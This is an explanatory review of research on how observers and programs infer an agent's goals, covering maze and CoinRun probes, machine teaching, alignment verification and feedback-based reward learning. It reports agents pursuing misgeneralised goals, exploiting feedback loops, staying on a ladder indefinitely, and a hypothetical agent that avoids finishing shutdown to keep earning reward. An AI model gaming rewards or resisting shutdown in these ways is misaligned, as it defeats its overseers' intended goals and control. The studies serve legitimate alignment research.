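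The team then looked at the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between seeing the maze and choosing a move. At one stage the network computes 128 maps of the maze, and 11 of these showed where the cheese was. To test whether the network used those 11 maps, the researchers replaced them with maps from other mazes. The most likely move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

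Raising one of the 32,768 activations often drew the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze. This worked better near the usual route to the top-right corner than far from it, and moving the cheese worked better still. The 11 maps therefore partly explain the network's cheese-seeking, but other parts of the network also contribute.

Paths can't provide this kind of causal evidence. But the researchers found the maps by looking for signs of the cheese, which they already had reason to think was one of the network's goals. Discovering an unsuspected goal this way would be harder. The behavioural tests were also the first to show that the network's destination depended on the maze.

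Evidence from inside the agent's network can even point to the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in CoinRun, a side-scrolling game in which the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end. One part of the network estimated value and another chose actions. The value estimates were highest next to the wall, which suggests that the agent's goal was to reach it. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. Someone who had inferred the goal from the value estimates would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

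Arghal and colleagues used internal evidence to find out whether an agent that makes a wrong move has misread the map. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B text versions of grids from 7-by-7 to 15-by-15 and told it to reach a goal square. The goal came from the prompt rather than from training in the grid, so the study does not test whether internal evidence can identify an unknown learned goal.

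Training elsewhere may still have affected the model's behaviour. In a grid with a key but no door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of episodes, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only the paths could mistake this for a second goal, much like the keys in Langosco's maze.

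To reconstruct how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a second, smaller network to predict the contents of each cell from the model's activations. The reconstructed maps were correct for roughly 70% of cells. They placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions on average but often missed walls. On average across grid types, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. In those cases, the model may have been pursuing the right goal using an inaccurate map.

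This explanation is uncertain, because an inaccurate map can make a bad move look sensible by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than they fitted the reconstructed maps. When the researchers altered the activations to test whether the model's actions would change accordingly, they saw an effect only when they changed every layer at once. The maps show that the model contains information about the grid, but not that it used this information to choose its moves.

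## Which paths help people most, and do people infer goals or copy moves?

In most of the experiments so far, agents moved without regard to who was watching. People move differently when they want an observer to learn something, and a program can select an agent's most informative paths to show. Both depend on a guess about how the observer will reason, and if that guess is wrong, the chosen paths can be less useful than random ones.

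### Doing a task and showing how to do it

A cook who is teaching a beginner may wash their hands conspicuously after touching raw chicken, so that the beginner notices that it matters. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), modelled the difference between doing a task in this way and simply doing it. Their model starts with an observer who uses inverse planning and assumes that the agent is just pursuing its reward. The demonstrator works out what this observer would conclude from each possible path $j$, and picks a path with probability

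$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'} P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j')^{\alpha}}$$

Here $R$ is the true reward function and $\alpha$ is how strongly the demonstrator favours informative paths.

Suppose the agent in the example grid wants pink and the observer will see only its first move. With $\beta$ at 1, a step left raises the observer's probability that the agent wants pink to 0.88, while a step up leaves it at 0.50. A perfect planner has no reason to prefer either move, but a demonstrator choosing between them goes left 64% of the time if $\alpha$ is 1 and 94% of the time if $\alpha$ is 5.

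The formula has no term for wasted effort, although the researchers capped path length and excluded very improbable paths. The model therefore predicts odd behaviour when extra moves carry little penalty, such as loops that repeat an informative move. On the example grid, an agent at column 1, row 2 could push against the left wall and stay where it was. Each push would multiply the odds in favour of pink by about 1.5, because an agent heading for yellow has two good moves in that cell and is less likely to waste a move than one heading for pink.

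In the first experiment, 59 online participants moved to one of three goal squares, each of which ended the episode. The "doing" group earned a bonus for reaching the right square. The "showing" group earned one based on how well a partner, who would see their path but did not know the goal, then did on the task. For two of the squares, the model predicted that a demonstrator would approach from a particular side, to avoid moves that also fitted another goal. The showing group approached from that side in an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the doing group. For the third square, the model predicted no difference, but the showing group took more swerving routes, perhaps to make it clearer that they were then heading straight for the goal.

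Entering a stop square already reveals the goal, so an early turn gives almost no extra information to an observer who sees the whole walk. Participants may have imagined a partner who was inferring the goal during the walk, which would make an early turn more useful.

In the second experiment, a yellow square ended the episode and was worth 10 points, white tiles were safe, and orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe or cost 2 points. Participants knew which colours were safe. Those just doing the task took efficient routes to yellow. Those demonstrating it wandered across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth where two safe colours met. They revisited cells 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those just doing it.

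These detours went over safe tiles, which were free to step on, and the two groups earned about the same. The experiment doesn't show how far out of their way people would go to teach if every move cost them money.

Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which did not account for the possibility that someone was teaching it. It recovered the true rewards more accurately from showing than from doing. A path across orange tiles suggests that they are safe, while a direct path over white tiles gives little evidence about orange. The researchers had also restricted the program so that only the goal could have a positive reward. Without that limit, a program could easily conclude that someone looping between orange and purple tiles was earning points there, like the agent in the boat race.

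The 2016 study did not report testing whether human observers learned more from these paths. The later *Communication in Action*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, models both how people plan such demonstrations and how they interpret them. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* extends the idea to feedback.

### Programs that choose what to show

In *machine teaching*, the teacher knows what the learner should conclude and how it learns, and looks for the smallest set of examples that will lead it to that conclusion. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) applied this to inferring rewards from behaviour. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so the learner only has to find one whose best policy does as well as the teacher's under the true rewards.

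An example modelled on one of theirs has two rows of three cells. The exit is at the top left, the cell next to it is grey, and the rest are white. An agent loses 1 point each time it enters a white cell. An agent that starts at the bottom right and walks along the bottom row to the exit shows that grey is no better than white, since it could have gone through grey in the same number of moves. An agent that starts at the top right and takes the long way round enters three white cells to avoid one grey one, so it must lose at least 3 points for entering grey. Both walks are optimal, but a learner can infer much more from the second about when a detour is worthwhile.

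Each choice the agent makes rules out some rewards. Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), first lists all the constraints that the teacher's complete policy puts on the rewards and removes the redundant ones. It then keeps adding the path that covers the most remaining constraints until none are left. On 20 random 9-by-9 grids, it needed about 17 single moves and one second per grid, and a learner given those moves chose wrongly in 0.7% of cells. An earlier method stopped after about eight moves, even in its slowest version, which took nearly three hours. Its learner chose wrongly in 19% of cells.

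A learner can learn more from the same examples if it knows that someone chose them to teach. In the grey-cell example, a learner that sees only the walk along the bottom can reason that a teacher who thought grey was terrible would have started at the top right. Brown and Niekum added this inference to Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and the resulting algorithm learned faster from well-chosen demonstrations in a simulated ball-sorting task. The same inference would mislead a learner whose demonstrator happened to start at the bottom.

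People are harder to teach than these programs because nobody knows exactly how people learn. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, using a simulated self-driving car that balances speed against distance from other cars. A cautious car and an aggressive one behave alike on an empty road, so the program searched 21,216 traffic situations for those in which the car's best path would reveal the most about its reward function to an observer.

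An exact observer discards every reward function for which the path is even slightly suboptimal, and needed only a single example. Huang and colleagues also modelled more tolerant observers. Some discard a reward function only if its best path is far from the one they saw, while others gradually lower its probability. They may judge "far" by lost reward, physical distance, or whether the two paths follow the same broad strategy, such as merging behind another car.

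After watching the examples, participants had to pick the car's path from four options in new situations. Their score combined correctness with confidence. Examples chosen for an observer who judges by physical distance and discards reward functions outright worked best, and did significantly better than the single example for the exact observer. That comparison somewhat favors the winner, because the researchers picked it after seeing all the models' results. Examples chosen for observers who judge by lost reward did worst of the three types on average, although one version of that observer is equivalent to the maximum-entropy model that researchers often use for inverse reinforcement learning.

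Even the best selection did not significantly beat eight examples from random situations, partly because people overgeneralised. Those who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it always merged in front, and did worse on such questions than people who had seen neither. When the researchers added examples to cover the missing strategies, the selection beat the random one (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). The number of examples barely correlated with performance.

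### Inferring rewards or copying moves

Someone who sees a car merge in front once and expects it to do so every time may not be thinking about its goals. They may be using *imitation learning*, which predicts an action from what the agent did in similar situations. Inferring goals and copying moves can lead to different predictions on a new map. If an agent walked left to a pink square and the square is on the right in the new map, an observer who inferred the goal predicts a step right, while one who copies moves by position predicts a step left.

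In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) asked whether people infer an agent's goals or copy its moves. They built one program that infers rewards and another that copies the actions taken in similar states, then made summaries of an agent's behaviour to suit each. They used SCOT to make the summaries for the reward-inferring program. For the copying program, they chose the states that most improved its predictions in other states.

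They used three domains: a 9-by-9 grid with five types of tile, a small Pac-Man maze, and a simulator of HIV treatment, in which the agent looks at six measurements of a patient and decides whether to give each of two drugs. In nearly every case, a program predicted the agent's actions best from the summary made for it. For the summaries and questions later given to people, the proportions of correct predictions were:

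| Summary made for | Program that reads it | Grid | HIV treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring rewards | Infers rewards | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Inferring rewards | Copies actions | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Copying actions | Copies actions | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Copying actions | Infers rewards | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The researchers selected these summaries and questions to show a clear contrast, so the gaps are larger than they would often be. But the gaps also reflect a difference in how the programs learn. A program that infers rewards may be able to determine how bad a tile is from a detour around it, and can then plan from any cell. A program that copies learns only what to do in the few cells along the detour and has no similar examples to guide it elsewhere. Conversely, a summary made for copying contains examples that resemble as many other states as possible, but it may omit the trade-off needed to distinguish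 two reward functions.

In the human study, 147 online participants each saw one summary of either the grid agent or the HIV agent, predicted nine actions, and explained how they had decided. In the HIV task, 78% described some form of copying, such as looking for similar test results, and only one person described inferring what the treatment was for. People who saw the summary made for copying were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for those who saw the other summary and 25% for random guessing.

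On the grid, participants did about equally well with either summary, getting 38% correct with one and 37% with the other. About 27% of participants described inferring a goal and 15% described copying, while the rest were too vague to classify. The 20 people who described inferring a goal got 66% right, and the 11 who described copying got 27%. These groups were small, and because participants chose their own methods, those who inferred goals may simply have understood the task better. Some participants also thought the agent was heading for the middle of the screen, although the instructions said that only tile colours mattered to it. Misunderstandings like this can make a summary fail even when people do infer goals.

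Lage and colleagues suggest that people copy more in unfamiliar domains. In *Exploring How Information Shapes Human Inference from Demonstrations*, Ibs, Schäfer and Rothkopf (2024) used the same two kinds of program to look for the point at which people switch between copying and inferring goals. Seventeen participants steered a robot across a 7-by-5 grid to a target area, without knowing where it was or how much fuel each type of cell used. Five demonstrations showed the routes that used the least fuel from different starting points. In each of 32 trials, participants found one route on the map from the demonstrations and another on a rearranged map where each type of cell used the same amount of fuel as before.

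On both maps, the reward-inferring program matched people's routes better overall. The copying program matched better on only 19 of the 224 routes on the rearranged maps, and 16 of those came from trials with more than seven types of cell. People may therefore switch to copying when there are too many cell values to work out, but 19 routes are weak evidence for this. The task also encouraged people to infer rewards, because copying worked badly on the rearranged maps and they had to find the highest-reward route themselves, whereas Lage and colleagues' participants only had to predict the agent's next move.

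### Judging whether an update helped

People who correct an agent need to know whether it has improved. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat tested which demonstrations of reinforcement-learning agents help people judge this. The Minigrid environment contained coloured balls, lava and a goal tile that ended the episode. Agents gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for each step.

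The researchers had trained six policies, each on a different set of preferences about balls and lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the current agent and marked the actions they would have changed. The system then chose from a group of similar policies and proposed the one that best matched all the corrections so far. Each update therefore replaced the current policy with another that was already trained, and the new one could be worse.

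The researchers divided the 280 participants into four groups. One group was told only that the agent had been updated, and could not reject the update. The other three saw the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. One of these groups watched the policies on the board on which they had given feedback, and another watched them on a random board. The third saw a *salient-contrast* demonstration, which used the board on which the two policies' scores differed most.

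People who saw the feedback board were best at judging which policy did better on that board. But the salient-contrast group most often chose the policy that did better across a set of 18 boards. Its advantage was greatest when the new policy was worse overall. In those cases, it chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 42% for the feedback-board group, which therefore accepted most of the harmful updates. The feedback-board group may still have chosen carefully, because a policy can improve on one board and get worse on the others.

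Participants did not notice this weakness. They rated the feedback board higher for helping them see how their feedback had changed the agent, and the groups were similarly satisfied with the demonstrations overall.

A salient-contrast board is a diagnostic grid for two policies, and finding one doesn't require guessing either policy's goal in advance. But the program found the board by scoring both policies with the points that participants were supposed to care about. Participants also knew those points, so they were judging performance against a known standard. Whether such boards would help people discover an agent's unknown goal is a separate question. The program wouldn't need to know the right rewards if it chose boards where the policies behave differently, rather than boards where they score differently.

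### A short test of an agent's reward

If a person's rewards are known, a tester might not need to infer the agent's rewards at all, only to check that they lead to acceptable behaviour. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this to a driving test. They call an agent with policy $\pi$ *$\varepsilon$-value aligned* with a person whose reward function is $R$ if, in every state $s$,

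$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi}_R(s) \le \varepsilon$$

The left-hand side is the agent's regret from that state, measured by the person's standards. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the agent must be optimal by those standards.

Suppose a person gives pink 10 points and yellow 3, with a cost of 1 per move. On the example grid, pink is then the better choice from every cell. Two questions are enough to test an agent whose rewards depend only on the two colours and a constant cost per move:

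1. Does it prefer a six-move walk to pink over an eight-move one?
2. Starting directly below yellow, does it prefer walking to pink over stepping into yellow?

If the answer to the first question is yes, the agent loses points for moving. If the answer to the second is yes, it values pink over yellow by more than the points it loses in four moves, which is the largest extra distance on the map. An agent that gives pink 50 points and yellow 20 would pass, and should, because it would take the same paths as the person. But on a wider map with pink ten moves further away than yellow, the person would choose yellow and the agent would still go to pink.

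Brown and colleagues derive such questions automatically, from the kind of constraints SCOT uses. The constraints have to be strict, because otherwise an agent with no rewards could pass the test and then do anything. In a grid based on the island environment from AI Safety Gridworlds, with a green goal, white land and blue water, two preferences between paths were again enough. Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester who can build any environment, and see the agent's whole policy in it, needs only two environments to check approximate alignment on every map with the same states and rewards.

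These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The agent must be rational, meaning it always takes an action that is best for its own reward function. Its rewards must be a weighted sum of features that the tester also uses, and it must answer questions about its preferences correctly. If the tester can only ask what the agent would do in a given state, exact verification is impossible, so Brown and colleagues use approximate tests. The SCOT-based test was nearly perfect on random grids. In a pilot study with a driving simulator, where the tester's preferences came from real people rather than a known formula, the test was 72% accurate.

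A trained agent may not satisfy the first two assumptions. For example, no weighting of colours can express the goal of the agent that learned to walk to the top-right corner. That agent would pass any test in which pink was always in that corner.

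## How do people's inferences shape the feedback they give an agent?

Suppose someone is training an agent on the example grid and says "good" when it turns left towards pink. The person has inferred where the agent is going and is praising its progress. A program that treats praise as reward records a positive number for that move, even though the agent loses a point for making it.

People who watch an agent learn infer its goals and knowledge, and they give feedback based on what they expect it to do next. This is a problem for value learning, because many programs learn reward functions from feedback and usually assume that it reflects the reward for the behavior the person has just seen.

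### Praise as a signal

Ho and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, compared two accounts of how people teach. On the reinforcement account, a teacher hands out rewards for the learner to maximise. On the communication account, feedback tells the learner which actions are right, and the learner uses it to infer the policy $\pi^*$ that the teacher has in mind:

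$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{feedback}) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $f_i$ is the feedback on action $a_i$ in cell $s_i$. This is inverse planning with the roles changed, since the learner is now the observer and has to infer the teacher's intention.

The two accounts make the same predictions when the task is a single action, such as pressing a lever. To tell the accounts apart, the researchers used a 3-by-3 grid in which a dog starts at the bottom left and has to reach a house at the top right. A path runs up the left edge and along the top, and the other four cells are garden. The correct route is up, up, right, right.

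A teacher might give 0.5 for every correct move and −0.5 for every wrong one. The correct walk earns 2 points and then ends. But the dog can also return to the start from the middle of the top row by going down into the garden, down again and then left. The teacher punishes both moves down but rewards the move left because it leaves the garden, so the six-move loop earns 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 point. A dog that takes feedback as a sign of what is correct learns to go to the house, but one that maximises feedback, and doesn't discount the future too heavily, repeats the loop forever. Potential-based shaping never creates such a loop, because without discounting the rewards it adds sum to zero whenever the agent returns to where it began.

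In the first experiment, 39 online participants watched 24 dogs take one step each and gave feedback on a slider that ran from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Their feedback for the six-move loop totaled +1.20 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.83 to 1.61. The researchers also asked which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would prefer to nothing. Based on those answers, 36 of the 39 participants gave feedback that made at least one loop worth repeating.

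The teachers followed different strategies. Fifteen rewarded correct actions and punished incorrect ones, as the communication account predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could collect praise by walking back and forth. Neither account predicted this. Most of these 16 had mentioned the house when they described the task, so they had not simply misunderstood it. They may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it to reach the house. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the reinforcement account than for any one communication strategy.

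People created profitable loops about as often with physical feedback as with praise and scolding. In a follow-up, 40 people used a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and 40 used a purely verbal one. Thirty-six people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group created a profitable loop.

Each dog took only one step, so none of these teachers saw a dog exploit their feedback. Ho and colleagues therefore ran further experiments in which people taught a dog that improved over time, or learning algorithms that responded to their feedback. They report the same strong bias towards communication in all of these experiments. An earlier conference paper, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), also found this bias for isolated actions and for a dog learning over time.

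A teacher who notices the looping can stop it by rewarding the agent only when it reaches the house, or by punishing backward moves enough to cancel the praise. But if the learner interprets feedback as communication, rewarding only the arrival gives it very little information about the route.

### When the teacher has the wrong map

In the notches study, most people allowed that a walker might have misread the map. The person giving feedback can also misread it. Shaheen, West and Zhang tested how such misreading changes the feedback in a randomised trial with 211 participants, reported in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (2026).

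All participants helped to plan routes for an elf called Elfie, who had to cross a 6-by-12 grid to a cookie without falling into holes. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the ground was stable and the cliff edges were safe, and told the rest that the tiles were slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Participants never saw Elfie walk, so they couldn't check whether the description was true.

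Each participant gave three kinds of feedback. In *pairwise preferences*, they picked the better of two routes. In *trajectory corrections*, they dragged points on a planned route. In *off-switch interventions*, they stopped a plan by placing obstacles, and the program replanned from there. The researchers scored each answer by whether the resulting route was closer to the best route for stable ground or the best route for slippery ground, which keeps away from the edges.

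They then used a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. The intermediate variable was perceived risk, which they measured by asking people how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge. One regression estimates $a$, the effect of the instructions on perceived risk. Another estimates $b$, the effect of perceived risk on feedback with the instructions held constant. The product $ab$ is the indirect effect of the instructions on feedback, which passes through people's beliefs about the ground. The remaining effect, $c'$, is the direct effect.

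Everyone first saw pictures of both dry grass and ice, and the researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of these settings for the games. They analysed the two groups separately. The effects of the "safe" instructions, in standard deviations, were:

| | Grass setting | Ice setting |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions on perceived risk ($a$) | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Perceived risk on feedback ($b$) | 0.45 | 0.36 |
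| Indirect effect ($ab$), with 95% interval | −0.59 (−0.92 to −0.29) | −0.33 (−0.55 to −0.15) |
| Direct effect ($c'$) | −0.48 | −0.66 |

A negative effect on feedback means routes closer to the best one for stable ground. The indirect and direct effects add up to about one standard deviation in each group. Perceived risk accounts for a little over half of this total in the grass group and a third in the ice group.

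The effects did not differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback, though this doesn't establish that they are equal. A designer should therefore not expect switching from preferences to corrections to solve the problem. The indirect effects also did not differ significantly between the two settings, but the 95% interval for the difference (−0.64 to 0.10) includes sizeable differences.

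The finding that instructions changed the feedback is secure because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. They did not assign perceived risk, so the split between direct and indirect effects is less certain. Cautious people might both rate the edge as dangerous and prefer long routes, although the analysis adjusted for earlier measures of belief and behaviour. Nearly all the participants came from one university, and real misconceptions are often subtler than the difference between "safe" and "extremely slippery".

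A program that correctly models the ground as stable would misinterpret the second group's feedback. Because these people steer Elfie away from the edges even though this takes extra steps, the program would infer that they dislike edges or prefer longer routes.

### Choosing between unfinished paths

Designers often ask people to choose between two short clips of an agent's behaviour, known as *partial trajectories*. The agent may not have reached a goal by the end of either clip, so the person has to judge how well it is doing in each.

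In the example grid, the agent earns 10 points at pink and none at yellow, and loses 1 point per move. Two clips start from column 4, row 2. The agent moves up and then left in the first, and down and then right in the second. Both clips contain only ordinary moves and have a total reward of −2, so a program that models people as comparing rewards would predict that they choose each clip equally often. Most people would surely pick the first clip because it brings the agent closer to pink, which means they judge value as well as reward.

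Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three scores that a person might give a clip:

- The *partial return* is the sum of the rewards in the clip.
- The *cumulative advantage* is the sum of $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ over its moves, which adds up how far each move falls short of the best one. It is zero for a perfect clip and negative for any other.
- The *bootstrapped return* is the partial return plus the value that the person assigns to the last cell, $V(s_T)$.

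Now suppose that one person knows the map and another falsely believes that it wraps around, so that an agent leaving the right edge reappears on the left and one leaving the bottom reappears at the top. The second person thinks that the bottom-right corner is only two moves from pink:

| Clip | Rewards in the clip | Value of last cell, real map | Bootstrapped return | Value of last cell, if the map wrapped | Bootstrapped return |
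|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, left | −2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Down, right | −2 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 |

Both people want the agent to reach pink. If they choose between bootstrapped returns by the usual formula with $\beta = 1$, the first person picks "up, left" about 98% of the time, and the second picks "down, right" about 88%.

Cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return give the same prediction for the first person. When two clips start in the same cell and the person's beliefs are correct, the two scores differ only by the value of that cell, which cancels out. The second person's choices are a problem for a program that uses advantages and the real map, because it can explain why heading for the bottom-right corner is good only by placing a reward there.

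### Separating goals from false beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy's program learns both a reward and a value from people's choices. It models people as choosing between bootstrapped returns by the same formula, with $\beta$ at 1, and adjusts the rewards and values to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The values do not have to be correct for the real map, so a false belief about wrapping can go into them, and the program then sets them aside.

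Clips that end in the same cell help separate the two, because that cell's value cancels out. If one clip reaches a cell in two ordinary moves and another takes four, both people in the example prefer the shorter clip by 2 points, whatever they believe about the edges. The program also needs to compare clips that start in different cells, because if each pair shared a starting cell and rewards could depend on the move, potential-based shaping could shift points between reward and value without changing any choice.

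The researchers tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated choosers, one of whom believed that the grid wrapped around. The goal was a corner that gave a reward of 1 for every step the robot spent there. The method recovered the same reward function from both choosers. With three-step clips, it needed roughly 15,000 choices from each to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At five seconds per choice, that would take a person about 21 hours.

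In that test, the researchers had deliberately left out pairs of clips that ended in the same cell. Learning was faster when all clips ended in the same cell, especially when values were large compared with rewards.

They also worked out what happens when a program is wrong about how people choose. The table gives their answers to whether it would recover the person's preferences from unlimited data:

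| What the person compares | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes cumulative advantage | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption in every row because it includes partial return as the special case where every value is zero. But it does not protect against false beliefs if people judge clips by how far each move departs from what they think is best. The choices in the test were made by programs that compared bootstrapped returns, so the experiment could not show whether people compare them too.

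### When means become ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, ask how much harm results if a program treats people's choices as reports of reward. In their example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes the taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health.

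They prove that a program can learn value instead of reward when people compare single moves from the same state by bootstrapped return, but the program assumes partial return and gives each state one number. On the example grid, it would learn 9 for pink, 8 for the cells next to it, 7 for the cells beyond those, and so on, plus a constant that the comparisons don't determine. If the constant is zero, an agent can collect 9 once by entering pink and stopping, or 8 on every move by pushing against the wall in the cell below pink, so it never enters.

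Even a small amount of this confusion can be harmful, although rewards for progress can guide a learner. Marklund and colleagues show this with an example that has three states. In the first, the agent earns nothing, and its attempts to leave rarely succeed. In the second, the agent loses 1 point per step and can stay or move on. The third is the goal, where the agent receives a large reward and returns to the first state.

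Suppose attempts to leave the first state succeed 1% of the time and the goal is worth 20. An agent that always moves on earns about 0.19 points per step. Now suppose a program learns every reward correctly except the middle state's, which it learns as +1 instead of −1. Under the learned rewards, staying in the middle state earns 1 point per step, while moving on earns about 0.21. The agent therefore stays and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

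To state this generally, they describe the learned reward as a mixture,

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V^*$$

where $\beta$ is now the degree of confusion between reward and value, unrelated to the rationality parameter. For any fixed $\beta$ above zero, however small, the agent gets stuck in the middle state if the goal's reward is large enough and the first state is hard enough to leave.

Marklund and colleagues attribute this failure to two features of the environment. The agent cannot visit the most rewarding states often, and it can stay in or return to states with high value but poor reward. A coloured stop square is the most extreme case of the first feature, because the agent can enter it only once.

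The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the researchers expect that real learned rewards will seldom be an exact mixture of reward and value. But they give an example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a learned reward had to climb a ladder on the way to a key but stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also describe a hypothetical agent whose user wants it to shut down. If the agent earns learned reward for each step towards shutting down, it may have a reason to stay on and keep taking such steps.

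### When mistaking advantage for reward does little harm

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies a similar mistake and reaches a more reassuring result. It assumes that people choose between clips by cumulative advantage, while a program interprets their choices as comparisons of reward. The program then estimates the advantages and trains an agent to maximise their sum.

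On the example grid, the true advantages are the same numbers as in the earlier shaping example, 0 for a move towards pink and −2 for a step away, so the agent's best paths don't change. No loop can earn a positive total, because the best move in each cell earns zero and all others earn less. An agent that treats values as rewards could earn a positive total by looping.

When a program learns rewards from people's choices between single moves from the same cell, its mistake can depend on how it stores those rewards. If it stores one number for each cell, it learns values instead. If it stores one number for each move, it learns advantages, plus a constant for each cell that the choices don't determine.

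The mistake is harmless if the highest learned advantage in every cell is zero, but advantages estimated from choices may not meet this condition. If every entry on the example grid is too high by 1.5, a step away from pink earns −0.5 and the step back earns 1.5. The agent then gains a point each time it goes back and forth, so it never finishes. If every entry is too low by 2, an agent directly below yellow loses 8 points by stepping into yellow and 10 by walking the five moves to pink, so it chooses yellow.

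The researchers tested this on 90 small gridworlds with simulated preferences. They compared agents that treated the learned advantages as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest learned advantage in each cell. If the learned advantages around some loop added up to a positive total, they expected the agents that treated advantages as rewards to keep going forever, which is harmful only when the best policy ends the episode. If every loop had a negative total, they expected these agents to finish, which is harmful only when the best policy keeps going. The two kinds of agent performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and 73 of those differences matched the researchers' predictions.

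The correction described earlier for clips with stop states, which includes time after the episode ends, moved the highest advantages closer to zero but not to zero. When the estimates were good, the mistake helped, because Q-learning agents learned faster from the learned advantages than from the true rewards. The researchers still warn designers against relying on it, since they could not say what makes loops positive or negative.

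Taking the action with the highest learned advantage avoids the problem of loops, because adding a constant to every advantage doesn't change which action is best. But advantages depend on the map. If someone builds a wall across the route to pink, a move that had an advantage of zero may now lead to a dead end, while the reward for reaching pink is still 10.

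## Do results from coloured grids hold for richer tasks and goals?

Most of the experiments so far simplify the observer's job. The observer chooses from a short list of goals, each goal is a single square, one agent pursues the same goal throughout, and everyone can see the whole map. Studies that relax these conditions suggest that people can still infer goals sensibly, but for several of the richer tasks, researchers have tested only a program as the observer.

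### When the observer has to think of the goals

In the block-stacking task described earlier, participants knew that the agent was spelling one of five words. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) removed the list in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, telling participants that the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell. This left between 145 and 807 possibilities. A hundred people each watched 8 of 16 animations. At each pause, they could type as many guesses as they liked and delete old ones.

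People are unlikely to plan for every possible word, although a program can. The researchers' model instead generates a few words that would complete the letters already stacked, then uses inverse planning to discard those for which the agent's moves would make no sense. When the agent has stacked "ink", the model may generate "pink". If the agent then puts the T on top of the P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because the agent would have to take the T off to use the P.

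Some words come to mind more easily than others, so the model gives each suggested goal $g$ a weight of

$$w(g) = \frac{P(g)\,P(\text{path} \mid g)}{Q(g)}$$

The top of the fraction is the usual score from Bayes' rule, and $Q(g)$ is the probability that the model suggests $g$. Suppose "pink" and "drink" are equally common and explain the moves equally well, but the model suggests "pink" four times as often. Each suggestion of "pink" then gets a quarter of the weight of each suggestion of "drink", so the two words end up with equal probability.

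The formula can't correct for a goal the observer never thinks of. That goal gets a probability of zero, as aimless wandering did in the earlier calculation when the list contained only the two corners.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared each model's guesses with people's, using a score of 1 for identical distributions and 0 for no words in common:

| Compared with people's guesses | Similarity |
|---|---|
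| Suggests words, then checks them by inverse planning | 0.33–0.36 |
| Checks every possible word | 0.31 |
| Suggests words without checking them | 0.30–0.32 |
| Half of the participants against the other half | 0.44 |

These differences are small. Better evidence for inverse planning comes from animations in which some obvious completions made no sense given the agent's moves. People were considerably more accurate on these than the model that only completed words. They also made mistakes they would have avoided by checking every word. When the first few letters were misleading, people kept guesses such as "atom" and "custom" for too long, as did the version of the inverse-planning model that considered only two words at a time.

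The researchers excluded 36 of the 800 sets of responses because the participant never updated their guesses, and another 139 because the participant added guesses but never removed any. They considered this a failure to follow instructions. But some of these people may simply not have been ruling words out, so excluding them could make inverse planning look more common than it is.

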